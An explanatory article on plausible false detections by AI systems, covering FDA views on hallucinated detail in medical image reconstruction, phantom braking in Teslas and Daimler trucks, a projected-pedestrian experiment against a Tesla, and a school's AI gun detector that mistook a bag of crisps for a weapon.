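Granstedt and colleagues at the FDA define a hallucination as an error that looks plausible. They call it "impactful" if it harms the device's performance at its task and "benign" if it makes no significant difference. An obvious error, such as streaks from a scan with missing angles, is an ordinary artefact even if it makes the image useless.

How plausible an error looks matters because doctors can correct for errors they recognise. Suppose an older method makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 scans and doctors notice 90% of them, so two affect patients. If a new method makes only 10 but doctors notice half, five affect patients. The new method would look better on a count of errors, although it does more harm.

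The definition is hard to apply because an error can fool a patient but be obvious to a specialist, and a benign error can become harmful if another doctor later uses the same image for a different purpose. Granstedt and colleagues propose a plausibility threshold but give no value for it. They say that finding one would require studies of particular users and tasks.

Some researchers recommend testing how well people or programs perform medical tasks with the images, such as finding lesions. Kc and colleagues point out that such a test covers only the chosen task, while false details are unpredictable. sFRC and reader studies work well together, since sFRC can find unexpected errors and a reader study can show whether those errors change a diagnosis.

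### What official guidance asks of manufacturers

Kc and colleagues report that US authorisations of AI software for reconstructing and processing medical images have grown by about 25% a year since 2018. They state that their paper does not represent FDA policy, so it does not require anyone to use sFRC.

The FDA's general guidance on such products, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a non-binding draft marked "Not for implementation". According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the draft encourages developers to explain how a model is built, test it on representative groups of patients, address bias and watch for declining performance after release. The FDA has placed the final version on the B-list of a guidance agenda, which has lower priority than the A-list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports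 that AI remains among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a manufacturer plans to make after approval. The manufacturer describes in advance the changes and how it will test them. This matters for reconstruction software because retraining a network can remove some false details and introduce others.

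In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) names hallucinations that look entirely credible as one of the risks. The discussion paper suggests judging risk by how much a device does on its own and how serious an error's consequences would be. Manufacturers would first test a device on benchmarks, then confirm that it works in realistic clinical conditions. The evidence could range from old patient records to a randomised trial.

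These are proposals for comment and set no current requirements, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They apply to devices in which generative AI is integral to the output. That seems to include a scanner that uses a diffusion model, but it is less clear whether it includes one that uses a U-Net, even though both can produce false anatomy. Until the FDA issues formal guidance, it expects to apply its existing risk-based rules, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

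## False obstacles and false weapons in deployed systems

Software driving a car at motorway speed has a second or two to decide whether an obstacle is real, whereas a doctor who doubts a scan can order another. If the software gets this wrong, the car may brake hard on a clear road, which drivers call phantom braking. Some phantom braking comes from false structure in a learned vision system, but a wrongly configured radar can also cause it, so each case needs its own investigation.

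### From a false detection to the brakes

A false obstacle passes through several stages before a car brakes for it:

1. **Sensor.** A camera records light. A radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure distance and speed.
2. **Detector.** A network looks for objects in each camera frame, and other software turns the radar echoes into a list of objects.
3. **Tracker.** The tracker predicts where each object should be in the next frame and looks for a match. It usually confirms an object only after several matches.
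4. **Fusion.** The software combines the objects from different sensors and works out which ones are the same.
5. **Braking decision.** The software estimates whether the object is in the car's path and how soon they would collide.

Newer systems often merge several of these stages into one network, which makes it harder to find out where an error began.

The last stage commonly uses the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A shadow mistaken for an object seems to stand still on the road, so the gap closes at the car's full speed. At 110 km/h, a false obstacle 46 metres ahead leaves 1.5 seconds, while a real car at the same distance travelling at 100 km/h leaves about 17 seconds. A false stationary obstacle can therefore look far more urgent than most real traffic.

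### One error in a million frames

Suppose a detector reports a false obstacle in one frame per million. If its camera records 30 frames a second, the error occurs about once every 9.3 hours of driving. A fleet of 695,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would produce about 75,000 false detections a day.

Requiring the tracker to match a detection in several frames can remove nearly all false detections, provided the errors are independent. If the chance of an error in each frame is one in a million, the chance of errors in three given frames is 1 in 10¹⁸. One car would have to drive for about a billion years to expect a single case.

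Errors caused by a shadow are not independent, because the shadow is still there in the next frame. Suppose that after each false frame there is a 90% chance that the next one is false too. The errors then come in bursts that average ten frames. At the same overall rate of one false frame per million, a burst occurs about every 93 hours. To last three frames, a burst has to continue twice, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The three-frame rule removes only the other 19% of bursts, so a car would still have a burst that passes the rule about every 114 hours.

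Waiting longer would remove more false detections, but a car at 100 km/h travels about 1.9 metres in two extra frames and nearly 14 metres in half a second. A strict rule also delays the response to real obstacles. If the detector finds a real pedestrian in 80% of frames, independently, it finds the pedestrian in all of the first three frames only 51% of the time. Requiring detections in any three of the first five frames raises this to 94%, and independent false detections would still almost never pass.

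### When sensors have to agree

Checking with a different kind of sensor helps more than looking again with the same one. For example, a shadow that a camera mistakes for an obstacle won't show up on radar, because a shadow reflects no radio waves. The table shows results for two hypothetical sensors whose errors are independent.

| What triggers braking | Real obstacles missed | False obstacles |
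|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 5% | 1 in 1,000 scenes |
| Radar alone | 10% | 1 in 1,000 scenes |
| Both together | 14.5% | 1 in 1,000,000 scenes |
| Either one | 0.5% | 2 in 1,000 scenes |

Requiring the camera and radar to agree nearly eliminates false obstacles but misses almost three times as many real ones as the camera alone. Real fusion software is more flexible than either rule. It can use the radar for distance and the camera for object type, and it can accept a very strong signal from one sensor without confirmation from the other.

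The weakness is again that the sensors' errors may not be independent. A bridge can cast a dark band across the road and also return a strong radar echo, so the camera and the radar may both report something in roughly the same place. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, truck drivers have told regulators about false braking set off by overpass shadows and by guardrails on curves.

### Phantom braking on American roads

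The most suggestive evidence against a camera system comes from an inquiry into Tesla by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) opened the inquiry with 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 cars. When the agency closed it on 29 June 2026, the inquiry covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, according to *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

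In a typical report, a Model 3 or Model Y on cruise control or Autopilot lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of the pattern in Tesla's data also matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That is roughly what one would expect if camera errors could now trigger braking without confirmation from radar.

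Learned vision is a plausible cause of the braking, but NHTSA did not name a cause. Sunny roads with shadows are common, and the complaints don't show how often the same cars crossed shadows without braking. Publicity affected the number of complaints, which rose around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and news coverage. Cruise control can also slow a car for reasons unrelated to obstacles, such as a wrong speed limit.

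NHTSA closed the inquiry based on its assessment of harm. It found no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop, drivers typically overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the vehicle behind did not get close enough to hit them. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022, and reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA added that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

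False braking by heavy trucks has a worse record. In October 2025, NHTSA upgraded an inquiry into about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks made by Daimler Trucks North America. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 reports that may relate to the problem, including 24 that involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Reports were less common than for Teslas, with one for every 720 trucks compared with one for every 27 Teslas.

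Report counts are therefore a poor guide to danger, though the two inquiries also cover different systems. The Daimler inquiry concerned automatic emergency braking (AEB), which intervenes when a crash seems imminent, while the Tesla inquiry excluded AEB and concerned cruise control and more automated versions of it. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by only about 5 mph. That may well be true, but a small number could still have been violent stops.

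The cause of the problem in the Daimler trucks is unknown. NHTSA compared four braking systems and found that three versions of Detroit Assurance failed at similar rates, while a different system, OnGuard, had far fewer claims on the same truck models. This suggests that the problem lies in the braking system rather than the truck, but doesn't show whether the cause is a camera error, a radar error or an overcautious braking rule.

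In November 2026, the truck maker Paccar issued a recall over a radar software fault. The software failed to save its settings and reverted to a default position, so the radar worked as though it sat further left than it did. It could then treat a stationary or slow object in the left lane as one in the truck's path. This isn't pareidolia, because the object is real and the error lies in the radar's configuration. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that the recall covers more than 6,000 trucks, of which Paccar expects 0.1% to have the fault. That would be six or seven trucks, although the company already had eight warranty claims.

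### The French complaint

In 2026, eleven drivers in France filed a complaint with a court in Aix-en-Provence over violent braking for no apparent reason. They named no defendant because their cars came from several makers, including Citroën, Dacia, Ford, Peugeot, Skoda and Volkswagen, according to Caradisiac's *Freinages fantômes*. *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that the Transport Ministry is looking into possible software or sensor faults.

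Public attention began with Joanna, a driver whose Peugeot 208 stopped within three seconds on a motorway before another car hit it. She appealed for witnesses and received nearly 250 replies. Another driver, Aurélie, described a similar stop in which her passenger died. Three examinations of her car found no defect, and a court gave her a suspended prison sentence for involuntary manslaughter. Christophe Theuil, vice-president of the French federation of car experts, said that in certain weather emergency braking systems might detect objects that don't exist, but he did not rule out human error or other faults. The manufacturers say they found no anomaly in the crashed cars, according to Blick's *Le mystère des «freinages fantômes» sur l'autoroute inquiète*.

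An inspection that finds no defect in a car does not rule out or confirm a false obstacle. A camera and a network can produce one while working as designed, and the shadow or spray that triggered it is gone by the time anyone inspects the car. Camera frames and braking commands recorded at the time could show whether there was a false obstacle.

Martin's *Freinages fantômes* describes a survey of 400 affected drivers from a Facebook group, in which the car stopped completely in 40% of cases. People who join such a group are likely to have had the worst experiences, so this figure is not a reliable guide to phantom braking in general. On the government's reporting form, Démarches simplifiées' *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, owners can tick driving aids from a list that includes adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. That should at least help investigators separate systems that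 could brake for different reasons.

### Missed obstacles and needless braking

If p is the probability that an obstacle is real, braking is the better choice when

p × cost of hitting it > (1 − p) × cost of braking for nothing

Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times worse than a needless stop. The car should then brake when the probability that a pedestrian is there exceeds about 0.1%, even though almost every stop made on such weak evidence would be needless. If a lorry is following closely, a needless stop is much more dangerous. If that reduces the ratio to 10, the threshold rises to about 9%. A sensible compromise is to brake lightly at first, then harder if the evidence holds up.

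A stricter criterion would also cause systems to miss more real obstacles, an error regulators are examining too. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million Teslas. The alleged problem is that in poor visibility the software failed to detect that its own perception had degraded and to warn the driver properly.

Deciding whether to brake is harder at higher speeds. A car that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 48 metres from 100 km/h. At the higher speed, it must therefore start braking when the object is four times as far away and covers a sixteenth as many pixels. A rule that demands emergency stops from high speed pushes manufacturers to build cars that brake on weaker evidence.

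The US braking rule for new cars requires them to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The industry's main trade group has sued to block it, and the group's head, John Bozzella, said that without substantial changes the rule would make cars brake unpredictably, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Manufacturers have a financial interest in a weaker rule, but the objection is sound for a detector of fixed sensitivity, which can miss fewer obstacles only by raising more false alarms.

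On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* quotes the administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency cited tests in which 2025 models had trouble at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

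### What a false-activation test can show

The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) also sets out two tests for needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. These plates can return a strong radar echo. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails either test if its system adds more than a small amount of braking.

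These tests catch two well-known errors, but they can't show that false braking is rare. To be 95% confident that a car brakes falsely less than once in 10,000 hours, a tester would need about 30,000 hours of driving with no false braking. Neither test includes a shadow. The rule also requires the car to warn the driver when something such as dirt on a sensor stops the system from meeting the standard, but a confusing shadow seen by a clean camera wouldn't trigger that warning.

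ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A separate international standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, because the design can't cope with a situation or because people misuse it in ways the maker could have foreseen. Paccar's lost radar settings fall under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 applies when a network labels a shadow as an obstacle, an error that replacing the camera wouldn't fix.

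ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can address known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting its use. Unknown hazards are harder to address, and road testing and simulation can only make it less likely that many remain. Wu and colleagues' detector reported horses as pedestrians, a hazard that was unknown until someone tested the detector on photographs of horses.

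### Projected pedestrians

Researchers have also created false obstacles on purpose. In 2020, a team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel projected a picture of a person onto the road in front of a Tesla with its driver assistance on, and the car slowed down. Road signs inserted briefly into a video advertisement on a roadside screen also fooled driver-assistance systems.

The projection is a real picture, like the face on a decorated mug, so the detector correctly recognizes the pattern but mistakes it for something standing on the road. The experiments show that an attacker could cause such errors, but they can't show how often the errors happen on ordinary roads without one.

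The team proposed checking each detected object with several small, separate networks, each testing something different, before the car reacts. One check uses depth, because the top and bottom of an upright person shift in the image differently from a flat patch of road as the car approaches. Others check the context, such as whether a sign has a post, and whether the surface and lighting look right for a real object.

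Size is another clue. Suppose an object 1 metre tall and 1 metre away appears 1,000 pixels high in a camera's image. A person 1.7 metres tall would then appear 85 pixels high at 20 metres. If other evidence places an 85-pixel-high figure on a wall 60 metres away, the figure would have to be 5.1 metres tall.

A radar could also reject a projection, since light on tarmac produces no echo of a person. But the Tesla in the 2020 experiment had a radar and slowed down anyway, so a second sensor helps only if the software requires both sensors to detect the object. Each check risks rejecting something real. A pedestrian returns a much weaker radar echo than a car, and an ordinary context check would reject someone lying in the road. None of the checks would help with a solid object that the detector misclassifies.

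### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

Security systems have more time to respond than cars do, so a person can review a detection before anyone acts on it. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert software to search for guns in footage from more than 7,000 cameras. On 20 October 2025, it flagged a bag of Doritos held by Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting with three friends for a lift home from Kenwood High School.

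The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the dispatch time, which comes from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* describes the lawsuit. No court has ruled on the lawsuit's allegations.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | The alert reached the school system. |
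| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police officer reviewed the alert and cancelled it. |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. |
| 7.21 pm | Police sent officers to the school. |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The software gave the alert a 90% confidence rating, according to the lawsuit. An Omnilert employee then looked at the image and approved it before it went to the school. The company told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* reports that a spokesperson blamed the lighting, the bag's colours and the way Allen held it. Allen saw the picture afterwards and told The Banner that it looked like a bag of crisps.

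The three officials recognised the bag within two minutes. The system sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert, but the lawsuit alleges that the principal later opened the original alert and sent a screenshot of it to the school's officer, who forwarded it to police. The district first said the principal had not known about the cancellation, then revised its account.

Officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and found no weapon. The lawsuit alleges that the officers had the picture but didn't examine it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*.

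The students, who are Black, also allege civil rights violations. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded the software had not discriminated by colour. That finding doesn't settle whether race affected how people acted on the software's alert.

### Does human review catch false structure?

The school system and Omnilert both rely on human review. Omnilert says it sends reviewers anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst outcome, so it deliberately sets a lenient criterion for the software. At Kenwood, one review missed the false alarm and the next caught it, but the alarm still led to an armed response because the picture was passed on without the cancellation.

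The first reviewer probably added less protection than a second opinion should. If odd lighting makes a bag look like a gun in one frame, it can mislead both the network and a person who looks at that frame for a few seconds. The persistent shadow poses the same problem. Another camera's view, or the next ten seconds of video, would give a reviewer evidence that the software had not already used.

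Reviewers also have to be extremely reliable when false alarms are common. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day, a figure that comes from one side of a lawsuit. At that rate, a reviewer who correctly rejected 95% of the 60 false positives in a school week would still send police after three harmless people. News reports describe far fewer such responses, so either the reviewers do better than that or the lawyer's figure is too high.

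The same figure would make the 90% rating misleading. If the cameras recorded a real gun once a month and the software always caught it, only about one alert in 360 would be correct. The school system says Omnilert has also captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes, but it doesn't say how often.

According to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*, police responded to an Omnilert alert at Parkville High School a few weeks after the Kenwood incident. Staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon. Under the district's procedure, a safety official is supposed to validate an alert before police hear of it, so either a reviewer accepted the false alarm or the procedure failed again.

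The error is harder to undo once police arrive. An officer who hears "person with a weapon" expects a weapon much more than someone who sees the picture without explanation. Szymanek and colleagues found, in a study using moving dots, that people who expect a target need less evidence to report one. Nobody tested the officers at Kenwood for this effect. Still, review works best before anyone reports a possible gun to police, and whoever passes on an alert should also pass on any doubts about it.

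Reviewers who cancel harmless alerts every day may eventually make the opposite mistake and cancel a real one, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. Baltimore City's schools, a separate district, use walk-through scanners made by Evolv, which set off alerts for about 30% of the 14,000 students who enter each morning. Nearly all of these some 4,200 daily alerts are for things like laptops and drink cans. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that the scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next. Because the scanners misclassify real objects, these alerts aren't pareidolia, but they make the same demands on the staff who check bags.

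Reviewers cannot correct a miss, because it produces no alert for them to check. Omnilert did not detect the gun used in a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. CBS News reports that the gun was hidden, so a more lenient criterion for alerts would probably not have helped.

After the Kenwood incident, Baltimore County's schools promised annual reminders about how to treat alerts and told administrators to take any concerns to senior safety officials. The police promised to remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. These measures all depend on people remembering what to do when they think a student has a gun. If the lawsuit's account is right, changing the software would be more dependable. Once a reviewer cancels an alert, the software could stamp the picture "cancelled" or stop anyone from opening it without seeing the reviewer's decision.
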